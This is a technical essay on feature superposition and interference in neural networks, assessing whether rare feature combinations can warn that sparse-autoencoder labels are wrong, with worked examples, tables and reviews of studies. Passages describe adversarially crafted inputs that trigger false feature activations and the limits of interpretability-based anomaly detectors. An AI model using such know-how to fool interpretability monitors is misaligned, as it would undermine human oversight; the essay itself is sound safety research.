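# Detecting Unusual Feature Combinations as a Warning of Interference in Neural Networks

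## Features, interference and the proposal to watch for unusual combinations

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers. People try to read properties of the input from these lists, such as whether a text is in French or a photograph contains a dog. Networks appear to store many more properties than the lists have entries, so the stored properties overlap, and a reading of any one of them picks up traces of the others. Researchers call this interference. The traces are small on most inputs, but they may be larger when an input combines properties that seldom occur together, because training put little pressure on the network to keep those properties apart. One proposed safeguard is to keep statistics on which properties normally occur together and treat a rare combination as a warning that some of the readings on that input may be wrong.

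### Features as directions

The list of numbers at one layer of a network is its activation vector. A language model has one such vector per layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this space. If feature $i$ has the direction $v_i$, an arrow of length 1, and the strength $a_i$, which is zero when the feature is inactive, then the activation vector is roughly the sum

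$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_M v_M .$$

The view that networks represent features as directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of support. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) cites directions for the language of a text, the state of a board game and geographic location, as well as experiments in which moving the activation vector along such a direction changed the network's output. There are exceptions; for example, some language models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures.

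A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means storing more features than that by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers had speculated about it for some time, but the current account begins with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each training input was a list of made-up feature values, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When most features were active most of the time, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90 percent of the time, a network with two dimensions kept all five of its features, with their directions forming a pentagon.

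This causes little error on average because features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first feature, a negative value indicates the second, and zero indicates neither. The scheme fails whenever both are present, and only then, because 1 and −1 cancel to give zero. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, the expected squared error, summed over both features, is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for keeping one feature and always reporting the other as absent. Sharing therefore reduces the expected error by a factor of fifty.

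### Interference in the readout

To read feature $j$, one measures how far the activation vector reaches along $v_j$. In symbols this is the dot product $v_j \cdot h$. Putting the sum for $h$ into it gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j (v_j \cdot v_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i (v_i \cdot v_j) = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i (v_i \cdot v_j),$$

where the last step uses the fact that $v_j$ has length 1. The term $a_j$ is the feature's own activation. The remaining sum is the *interference*. Another feature contributes to it only if that feature is active and its direction is not perpendicular to $v_j$.

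A negative overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ lowers the reading, so it can hide a feature that is present. A positive overlap raises the reading, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) states that spurious activations become more likely as the overlap becomes more positive. A *false activation* occurs when the reading of an absent feature rises above the cut-off for counting a feature as active. Networks have some protection against interference. The toy models subtract a small constant from each reading and then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These steps remove negative interference and small positive interference, but they also shrink the true signals a little.

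The pentagon shows how a combination can defeat that protection. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions overlap by −0.81. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. When one feature is active alone at strength 1, its neighbours read 0.31 and stay below the cut-off. When two non-neighbouring features are active together, each at strength 1, the feature between them reads 0.62 and counts as active, although it is absent. The two active features read 0.19 each and count as absent. The middle feature alone at strength 0.62 would produce exactly the same activation vector, so a more sophisticated readout would not help unless it used information about which explanation was more plausible.

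### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

In a toy model the feature directions are known. In a real network someone has to estimate them, and the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually many more than the vector has entries, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the plain version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the strength of entry $k$ and the rebuilt vector are

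$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad \hat h = \sum_k z_k d_k ,$$

and training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$. The first part of this expression rewards an accurate copy. The second charges for total activation, which pushes most of the $z_k$ to zero.

Each entry in the dictionary is a *dictionary feature*, which may or may not match a feature that the network itself uses. One SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million ever fired. Whoever trains an SAE chooses the size of its dictionary, so neither number measures how many features the model contains.

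Interference also affects SAEs. The quantity $u_k \cdot h$ has the same form as the readout above, with $u_k$ in place of $v_j$, so every active feature $i$ contributes $a_i (u_k \cdot v_i)$ to it. Many SAEs learn $u_k$ separately from $d_k$, which allows training to turn $u_k$ away from directions that would otherwise interfere with the readout. Any part of $h$ that the sum of features doesn't account for adds a further error, which Shi and colleagues separate from interference in their version of the formula.

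A dictionary feature starts out unnamed. To give it a *feature label*, a person or a language model looks at inputs on which it fires, typically those where it fires most strongly, and writes a short description such as "text in French". A common way to check the description is to have a language model use it alone to predict where the feature will fire. High scores on this check are weaker evidence than they seem, because in an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that the survey reports, SAEs whose directions were kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A description written from the strongest examples in ordinary data is also untested on other kinds of input.

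A false activation misleads anyone who relies on the feature's label to understand the input. For example, a reviewer might search a model's conversations for a dictionary feature labelled "instructions for making a weapon". If interference from several unrelated features activates it, the reviewer will mistake a harmless conversation for a dangerous one. A researcher using the labels to explain a model's answer would base the explanation on a property the input doesn't have.

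Interference is only one reason a feature's label may not fit an input. The label may have been too narrow from the start, so that the feature is firing correctly on something its description leaves out. Or the SAE may have drawn its boundaries badly in regions its training data didn't cover. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that nothing explicitly calibrates those boundaries outside the training distribution. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether the most active SAE concepts fitted each of 400 images, 200 of familiar kinds and 200 from shifted datasets. The labels fitted less often on the shifted images, and the gap was wider in later layers. This result is suggestive but hard to attribute, because the three faults look the same from the outside.

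### An example with random directions

To estimate interference in a space of realistic size, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and stores 16,384 features, four per dimension, as randomly chosen directions of length 1. On a given token, 100 of these features are active, each at strength 1.

Two random directions in this space typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016, as often negative as positive. One active feature therefore hardly disturbs another. The overlaps from a hundred active features partly cancel because their signs are random, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}/64$, about 0.16. With a cut-off of 0.5, an inactive feature has to be 3.2 standard deviations above zero to count as active. The chance of that is about 0.0007, so roughly 11 of the 16,284 inactive features are wrongly counted as active on every token. A cut-off of 0.7 reduces this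 to about one false positive every sixteen tokens, but it also misses two or three of the hundred active features. The same calculation gives much worse results for 200 active features.

| Active features | Cut-off | False activations per token | Active features missed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 190 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 12 | 17 |

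Arranging the directions more carefully would not reduce the average overlap by much. A lower bound in the survey implies that 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0135, and random directions are already within about 15 percent of that minimum.

The calculation is reassuring because positive and negative overlaps cancel, but whether they cancel depends on which features are active. If all 100 active features overlapped positively with the same absent feature, by 1/64 each, that feature would read 1.56, higher than if it were fully present. This would almost never happen by chance, but an attacker might design an input that causes it. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never contains.

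The random model is a problem for the proposed safeguard, because if directions are random, an unfamiliar set of 100 features leaks as much on average as a familiar one. Only the number of active features and their strengths matter, so a simple count would make a better warning than a record of combinations. Rarity matters only if the directions depend in some way on which features occur together.

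When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model on features that always occurred together, it gave them perpendicular directions if it had enough dimensions. In one run, with two groups of ten such features and ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps were between members of different groups. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. With this arrangement, a familiar combination would cause little interference, and a mixture of features from separate groups would cause more. But some of that extra interference would be negative, because two features with opposite directions would cancel if they did occur together, causing a missed feature rather than a false activation.

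A different pattern appears in more realistic data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to appear together often had directions that pointed the same way, especially when the compression was severe or when training penalised large weights. The presence of "December" then adds to the reading for "Christmas", which usually helps because the passage usually mentions Christmas too. Interference can therefore be large on familiar inputs and do no harm. They note in a footnote that the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal on inputs whose correlations differ from those in training. On this account, one would expect trouble from a passage that contains "December" but none of the words that normally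 surround it, which is unusual partly because of what is absent.

Both sets of experiments used small networks with known features. Real language models show some of the same structures, such as clusters of related features and months arranged in a circle, which suggests that their feature directions are not random either. We can't infer from this how often rare combinations cause false activations in those models.

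### The proposal as three claims

The proposal rests on a chain of claims, and each has to hold for the next to be worth anything:

1. Rare combinations of active features cause more false activations than common ones.
2. A detector can measure how rare a combination is at runtime, that is, while the network is processing the input.
3. When the detector is quiet, a user is justified in trusting the feature labels on that input.

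Finding more false activations on unusual inputs would not be enough to support the causal claim, because those inputs may simply activate more features. In the random example, doubling the number of active features from 100 to 200 multiplied the false activations by seventeen at a cut-off of 0.5. A fair comparison would hold the number and strength of active features fixed and vary only how familiar the combination is.

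The measurement claim is partly circular, because a detector that works from SAE outputs relies on readings that are themselves subject to interference. In the pentagon, two features that rarely occur together look like one ordinary feature when they do, so a detector that counts which features fire together would miss the combination.

A detector needs to be most reliable when people trust a label because no alarm has sounded. One that catches half of the errors can still give useful warnings, but anyone who relies on the absence of an alarm is exposed to the other half. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, recommends using signals from SAEs only to send cases for closer review.

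### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, which is higher the more the input differs from recorded normal data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Studies of detectors usually report the *false-positive rate*, the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. At a rate of 1 percent, a detector that scores every token will raise about ten false alarms on an ordinary page of 1,000 tokens. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more anomalous inputs through.

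The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every anomalous input scores above every normal one. The AUROC averages over all thresholds instead of depending on one, so a detector with a high AUROC can still do poorly at the low false-positive rates that a user would tolerate.

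Both figures also depend on which inputs the researchers chose to call anomalous. Suppose they treat familiar text as normal and text on new subjects as anomalous. A detector might reach an AUROC of 0.99 on that test even if the network handles nearly all of the new text without any false activations. The detector's AUROC could be close to 0.5 if the same inputs were labeled by whether a false activation had occurred.

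## Checking that unusual combinations cause false activations

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on the training data, so a combination of features influences training only as much as it occurs there. If $P(S)$ is the share of training inputs on which exactly the features in the set $S$ are active, and $L(S)$ is the network's average error on those inputs, then training reduces

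$$\sum_S P(S)\,L(S).$$

A combination that never occurs has $P(S) = 0$, so no error the network makes on it increases the expected loss. This is the main argument for the proposal's first claim, that rare combinations cause more false activations than common ones.

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley suggest that networks learn to cope with interference among overlapping features that occur together in training, but that other combinations may activate a feature that is absent. The paper came out of 16 days of research at the security company NCC Group. It is undated, but it cites work from 2025, so it was written no earlier than that year. It is visibly a draft, with notes to add missing graphs still in the text.

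For example, suppose that features A, B and C each overlap by 0.2 with an absent feature T, and that a feature counts as active above 0.5. T reads 0.2 when one of the three is active and 0.4 when two are, so neither case causes an error. When all three are active, T reads 0.6 and is wrongly counted as active. If A, B and C often occurred together in the training data, training would correct this error by turning one of their directions away from T or raising T's cut-off. If they never occur together, the error doesn't arise during training, so the directions and the cut-off aren't adjusted to prevent it.

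This explains how such an error could survive training, but not why we should expect it. If feature directions were random, how common a combination is would make no difference to its interference. Rare combinations would be more prone to false activations only if training reduced interference in common ones below the random level, or shifted the unavoidable overlap onto rare ones. Training can also prevent false activations in combinations it never included. It penalises A's overlap with T on every input where that overlap contributes to an error, so if A occurs with many different partners, the overlap may become too small to cause a false activation with new partners either.

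### A digit classifier that reads a mixed 3 and 0 as a 5

Wilkinson and Anley tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their network computes 128 features from the pixels, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero, and then splits into two branches. One branch passes the features straight to a final layer that chooses a digit. The other compresses them into two numbers, expands these back into 128 estimated features, and passes the estimates to the same final layer. The direct branch classified 95.81 percent of the test images correctly, and the compressed branch 94.34 percent. Compression therefore costs about 1.5 percentage points on ordinary digits, even though nearly 40 features share the two dimensions. (The network never used most of the 128.)

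When Wilkinson and Anley plotted the feature directions in the plane, the directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. The sum of two vectors points between them, so an image that activates features for both 3 and 0 should produce a vector that points towards 5. They drew such an image by hand, using only the darkest and lightest pixel values. It activated one feature for 0, two features for 3, and no others. After compression and expansion, four features for 5 were active, and the compressed branch classified the image as a 5. The direct branch leaned towards 3.

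This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, because the two branches start from the same features and end in the same classifier. The features for 5 were off before compression and on after it, so neither an overly narrow label nor a real resemblance to a 5 can explain the result.

This example is much weaker evidence of how often unusual combinations cause false activations. Wilkinson and Anley chose 3 and 0 after looking at the plot, and they report no other pair. The error is also hard to avoid in two dimensions. If the directions for ten digits were evenly spaced around a circle, 30 of the 45 possible pairs would have at least one other digit between them, and another 5 pairs would cancel out. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the sum of two directions seldom points close to a third. Mixing all 45 pairs and counting the false activations would have been an easy way to estimate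 a rate for this network, though not for a larger one.

### Overlaps in a language model's dictionary

To test whether the same thing could happen in larger models, Wilkinson and Anley measured the angles between dictionary features in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They chose an SAE with about 65,000 dictionary features and, for each one, ranked the others by cosine, which equals the overlap when directions have length 1. The closest neighbour had a cosine of 0.49 on average, and the 27th closest had 0.25. They infer that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours, when active together, would raise its reading at least as much as the feature itself would, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

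This inference assumes, among other things, that the neighbours are about as strong as the feature normally is; at half that strength, it would take eight. The cosines are averages over all the dictionary features, so many features have fewer close neighbours than the averages suggest.

The inference also assumes a linear readout along the feature's own direction, which many SAEs don't use. Even when this readout fails, the vector may contain enough information to correct it. Suppose the four neighbours are perpendicular to one another. Their sum has length 2 and lies 60 degrees from the absent feature's direction, so the linear readout gives 1 for the absent feature, the same as for each of the four that are present. But the four explain the vector exactly, so a method that finds the best joint explanation doesn't need to add a fifth. In the pentagon, by contrast, one feature explained the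 vector just as well as two.

A more serious problem is that close neighbours may be related in meaning. Among 65,000 random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, the closest neighbour would typically have a cosine below 0.1, so crowding alone doesn't explain a cosine of 0.49. Part of the difference probably comes from dictionary features that represent similar things, such as two kinds of legal text. When such features fire together, the combination is familiar and the higher reading may well be correct. Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that they haven't separated this kind of overlap from overlap between unrelated features.

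Wilkinson and Anley's toy models give a rough idea of the second kind, because the features in them were independent. In networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions, the direction that overlapped most with a given feature was on average 8 to 12 degrees away from perpendicular, a cosine of 0.14 to 0.21. It would take five to eight neighbours that close to imitate a feature at full strength. This deviation from perpendicular shrank as the networks grew, then rose again in the larger ones. Wilkinson and Anley could not explain the rise, so extrapolating to the size of a language model would be unwise.

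In a language model, features also can interfere only if they are in the same activation vector. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, largely determines which features share a vector, and Wilkinson and Anley say it isn't clear how it would bring an unusual combination together. A document about an odd mixture of subjects might never produce an unusual combination of features at any single token.

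### Errors that follow from feature geometry

Stevinson and colleagues studied interference in more detail by looking for small input changes that make a network give the wrong answer. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress the input into fewer numbers than there are classes before it answers. Because the rule is known exactly, one can check that a changed input still has the same correct answer.

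If the network reads class A along the direction $w_A$ and class B along $w_B$, the small change $\delta$ that most favours B over A is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_B - w_A),$$

where each column of $W_e$ is the direction in which the network stores one entry of the input. In words, each entry should change in proportion to its direction's overlap with the difference between the two class directions. When directions overlap, this includes entries that have nothing to do with either class.

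Stevinson and colleagues then ran a search that repeatedly changes the input in whichever direction increases the error fastest. The changes it found closely matched the formula. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes scored about 0.

This agreement is weak evidence of interference because, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two class scores. A search that follows gradients should find nearly the same change whether or not the classes interfere. A search method that doesn't use gradients matched the formula less closely, at 0.55 for 90 classes. The control experiments are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. With two dimensions, its accuracy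 on deliberately altered inputs fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 11.1 percent with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 percent with five classes to 33.5 percent with twenty.

They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and compared the patterns of overlap. With six independent classes in two dimensions, the patterns hardly resembled each other, with an average correlation of 0.18. When each input had a partner that was always active with it, the correlation rose to 0.47. When the classes followed a cycle, with neighbouring classes tending to be active together, it was 0.92. So the data can largely determine which features overlap, but only if the correlations in the data are strong enough. Where they are weak, a record of which features normally occur together is little help in predicting which ones interfere.

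Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final decision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other class scores a harmful change to an image would disturb. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Widening the layer barely made the classifiers harder to fool, with accuracy on altered images rising from 11.5 percent at the narrowest setting to 13.8 percent at the widest. The improvement should have been much larger if interference were the main cause of the vulnerability. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

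All of these inputs came from a deliberate search for errors. The combinations in them may be rare as well as harmful, but Stevinson and colleagues didn't measure how rare they are. Even if they are rare, most other rare combinations could still be harmless, because a search for errors picks out the most harmful ones.

### Predicting failed combinations from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, looked at ordinary combinations instead. They wanted to predict which concepts a language model would fail to combine, without running the model on the combination. Their *compositional interference* score starts from a set $S$ of directions $a_i$ that represent the concepts involved:

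$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} |\cos(a_i, a_j)| .$$

Each direction has an average absolute cosine with the directions in the set, and the score is the largest of these averages. For combinations of only two directions, the score gives the same ranking as the absolute cosine between them. The formula doesn't use how often the concepts occur together, so the score measures the geometry of the directions rather than the rarity of the combination.

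Lu and colleagues first tried the score on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" that a model translates into sequences of actions. They trained 24 small transformers, with activation vectors of 8 to 64 entries, on between 4 and 80 percent of the possible commands. They represented each word by its average activation vector across many commands. In models trained on more of the commands, these word vectors were closer to perpendicular, and the models did better on new commands. In the largest models, accuracy rose from 79 percent to 99.9 percent as the share of commands used in training increased. This fits the untrained-combination argument, although broader training data could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

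Within a single model, new commands with higher scores tended to fail more often. The correlation between score and correctness was negative in 21 of the 24 models, though usually small. The three exceptions were all at least 99.5 percent accurate, which left few errors to predict. The trend mostly held when Lu and colleagues compared commands of equal length, but it was weaker for the shortest ones. Many of the failures on those short commands seemed to come from applying an operator incorrectly, such as producing three jumps for "jump twice".

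They then asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, questions that require two steps, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. They kept only questions whose steps the model could answer separately, so a failure meant it had not combined facts it knew. In a third test, they asked for facts in ten languages other than English and compared the activation vector for the fact in English with a set of directions typical of text in the other language.

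| Task | What the model combines | Correlation between score and correctness, item by item |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Words in a command | −0.28 to 0.05 across 24 models |
| Two-step questions | Two facts | −0.21 |
| Facts in other languages | A fact and a language | −0.29 (Dutch) to −0.08 (Chinese) |

Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855 for the two-step questions, but they calculated it by sorting the questions into bins by score and comparing the bins' average accuracy. Averaging removes most of the variation that the score doesn't explain. For individual questions, the correlation is −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in correctness. That may be enough to choose a set of difficult test questions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the model on a particular input.

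The result for two-step questions also depends on a correction. Activation vectors for the same type of question formed clusters, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.178, meaning that the model tended to do better on questions with higher scores. The correction is reasonable in principle, because otherwise the angles mostly reflect the type of question. Lu and colleagues also show that the expected trend appears when they look at each pair of clusters separately. But they identified the clusters by inspecting plots, which leaves more room for judgement than I would like in a step that can change the sign of the result.

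The language test measured how well the score ranked questions by risk, using PR-AUC. This is roughly the share of real errors among the questions ranked riskiest, averaged over different cut-offs. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC equal to the model's overall error rate. The score beat that baseline in all ten languages, with a large gain for Dutch (0.42 against 0.22) and a small one for Korean (0.77 against 0.71).

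Most of these errors are probably not false activations. Compositional interference measures the overlap among concepts that are present, whereas a false activation depends on their overlap with a feature that is absent. Suppose two active features are perpendicular, and an absent feature lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. The active features don't interfere with each other, so the pair gets the lowest possible score. But each adds 0.71 to the absent feature's reading, for a total of 1.41, which is more than if the feature were fully present. Lu and colleagues say they consider only destructive interference, in which overlap makes the active features harder to recover. They also recorded wrong answers rather than the readings of individual features. They found support for a link between geometry and failure, but didn't test whether rare combinations fail more often than common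 ones with the same angles.

### Networks suppress small leaks

When a network computes with overlapping features, small leaks between them would build up from layer to layer until the signal was lost, so toy models of this kind of computation seem to require some form of error correction. In work from Apollo Research, described in a 2024 forum post, a researcher named Stefan looked for error correction in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. He rotated activation vectors from an early layer by increasing angles in random directions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. He found no such *activation plateau* when he started from random vectors.

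Rotating a vector by 40 degrees makes the component in the new direction about 64 percent of the vector's length. If that direction is random, it overlaps any given feature by only about 0.036 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the rotation typically changes a feature's reading by about 2 percent of the vector's length. The plateau is evidence that the model tolerates many tiny leaks at once, which combinations of unrelated features, familiar or unfamiliar, would also usually cause. It provides little evidence about what happens when several leaks add up on the same feature.

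If the model corrects errors by distinguishing features from noise, it should respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread across several features. This is known as *feature-specific error correction*. Similarly, Stefan found that moving one real activation vector towards another had more effect than moving it in a random direction. He later wrote that he was less confident in this result because differences between the baselines might explain much of it. A commenter on the post also argued that superposition isn't needed to explain either result, and that a model that works well on normal inputs would behave the same way. Later experiments on six families of language models found a modest effect of the predicted kind for directions that represent concepts such as gender, but none for random directions.

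If error correction works like this, it behaves roughly like a threshold. The network removes the interference from an unusual combination when the total on each feature is small, but passes it on as a real signal once the total is large enough. Most unusual combinations would then be harmless, and a detector that flagged all of them would mostly raise false alarms.

The plateau appears in the model's output, after later layers may have removed the disturbance. An SAE at an early layer decodes the vector before that happens, so it could show a feature as active when the feature's label is wrong for that input, even if the signal doesn't affect the model's behaviour. An experiment that measured only the model's answers would miss such a false activation.

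### Unusual combinations can also remove useful interference

Interference can also help when related features occur together, as the example of "December" and "Christmas" showed. Prieto and colleagues found a stronger case in a network they trained to compress the words of Wikipedia passages. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was very weak. The network recovered the word much better from real passages, because related words increased that output. Interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative constant and a ReLU kept the same words from activating "Beatles" when it was absent.

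For a feature like this, an unfamiliar combination is more likely to cause a missed feature than a false one. If a passage mentions the Beatles in the middle of a discussion of tax law, the words that usually accompany the band are missing, so the feature's activation may stay below the cut-off. A warning on such a passage would be justified, but a user who took it to mean that an active feature was false would be looking for the wrong error.

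An unusual combination can also cause less interference than a familiar one. In the same network, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel when all twelve are present. A passage that names every month is presumably much rarer than one that names only December, but it is less likely to falsely activate "Christmas".

In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to filter out interference. The effect of an unfamiliar combination may therefore depend on which features it contains as well as how rare it is.

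### Rarity and interference as separate properties

The experiments show that some unfamiliar combinations cause false activations, at least in small networks with very few dimensions, and that the angles between features help to explain which ones. The proposal depends on a stronger claim. None of these studies compared rare and common combinations while keeping the number and strength of active features the same, and none counted false activations in a language model.

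An alarm for rare combinations isn't useful if they cause false activations only slightly more often than common ones do. If 5 percent of rare combinations and 4 percent of common ones caused false activations, 95 percent of the alarms would be false, and a user would learn almost nothing from them. A score that combined rarity with the angles between features might do better, because rarity alone can't separate the two cases in each row of the table below.

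| | Causes a false activation | Causes no false activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | Correct alarm: features for 3 and 0 together activate the features for 5 | False alarm: all twelve months are present, and their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel |
| Common combination | Missed error: with random directions and 100 active features, a familiar token has about 11 false activations | Correctly quiet: "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" in a passage that mentions both |

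## Building the record of which features normally fire together

To identify a rare combination of features, a detector has to compare it with a record of normal data. The natural choice is to store how often each feature fires and how often each pair of features fires together. Storing $P(S)$, the share of normal tokens on which exactly the features in the set $S$ are active, would be ideal, but exact sets are too specific to be usable. If 50 of 16,384 dictionary features fire on a token, that exact set will almost never occur again, even in ordinary text, so nearly every token would look new.

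A record of pairs can miss unusual combinations of three or more features. In the earlier example, features A, B and C pushed an absent feature over its cut-off only when all three were active. If each pair of them often occurs together, a record of pairs can't show that the trio is new. Counting triples would fix this, but 16,384 features form about 730 billion triples, and even counting pairs requires more data than one might expect.

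### Choosing the reference data

In principle, the model's own training data is the best source for the record, because it determined which feature combinations the model met. But few people outside the developer have this data for a large model, and it may run to trillions of tokens. Any attacks or corrupted text in it will also be recorded as normal.

The SAE's training data is usually much smaller and easier to get than the model's. The dictionary features were fitted to this data, so their readings should be most reliable there. Sometimes it also resembles the model's training data. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, using 500 million tokens from a version of the same collection. With chat models the two datasets often differ, because the model was trained further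 on conversations while the SAE may have been trained only on general text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend training the SAE on general text and then briefly on chat data, although the other methods they tried for chat worked about as well. A record for a chat model should also include conversations, or ordinary requests will look rare.

A third option is a trusted sample, meaning inputs that someone has checked or has good reason to think are harmless. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, used a version of this approach. Its detectors learned from inputs in one environment, then flagged inputs from a second environment that differed substantially from those in the first. This worked well on some tasks.

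A trusted sample is the right reference for judging whether an input resembles what people have already checked, but a worse one for detecting interference. A detector using a record built from customer-service chats would flag a question about medieval poetry, even though the model's training data probably included plenty of it. Trusted samples are also small, because checking inputs takes a lot of work.

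### Layer, dictionary, unit and cut-off

The record should come from the layer whose labels a user wants to rely on. Counts from one layer don't carry over to another, since each layer normally has its own SAE.

The layer also affects what a rare pair means. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined the most frequently active features at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Many features in the early layers tracked the token's position in its sentence or paragraph. The middle layers had more conceptual features. Near the output, some features raised or lowered the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A rare pair in the last layer may therefore reflect the spelling of the next word rather than an unusual mixture of subjects. If the labels describe subject matter, a middle layer is a sensible place to start.

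A larger dictionary can separate finer concepts, but it makes counting how often features fire together harder. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each feature also fires half as often, two independent features fire together a quarter as often, so each pair needs four times as much data.

One can count a pair when both features fire on the same token, or whenever both fire somewhere in the same input. Counting by token matches the mechanism, since features interfere only within one activation vector. Counting by input gives far more sightings. Suppose two independent features each fire on 1 token in 10,000, and the inputs are passages of 1,000 tokens. Each feature then appears in about 9.5 percent of passages, and both appear in about 0.9 percent. In 206 passages one would expect about two that contain both, compared with 0.002 tokens on which both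 fire. (Real features cluster in particular passages, so the gain would be smaller.)

People who build classifiers from SAE features face a similar choice. In 2024, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compared classifiers that used the features on an input's last token with ones that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the input. Which did better depended on the dataset. The case for counting by token is stronger for interference than for classification, and counts by input are best kept as a fallback for feature pairs with too little data.

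The last choice is how strongly a feature must fire to count as active. Counting everything above zero gives the most data, but it includes the weak activations that small amounts of interference can cause. A higher cut-off removes many of these but also loses some genuine activations. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the detector can't flag a token merely because more features than usual are active on it. But a feature can be set to zero simply because others are stronger, so this limit may be the only reason two features rarely fire together.

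No cut-off will remove every false activation from the record. If interference makes a feature fire wrongly on a common kind of text, the record will contain that error thousands of times, and the detector will treat it as normal.

### How much data a pair needs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Two independent features that each fire on 1 token in 10,000 should fire together on 1 token in 100 million, or about 10 times in a billion tokens. In 206,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, the expected count is 0.002, and the chance of never seeing the pair is 99.8 percent. When a pair is missing from a record that small, the reason is usually too little data.

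Firing rates in a real SAE vary widely. Song and colleagues report them in bands for a TopK SAE with 16,384 features. The table below uses the geometric mean of each band's endpoints as the firing rate and shows how often two independent features with that rate would fire together.

| Firings per million tokens | Dictionary features | Expected joint firings in 1 billion tokens | Expected joint firings in 206,000 tokens |
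|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.0002 | 0.00000005 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.13 | 0.00003 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 65 | 0.013 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 32,000 | 6.6 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 16 million | 3,300 |

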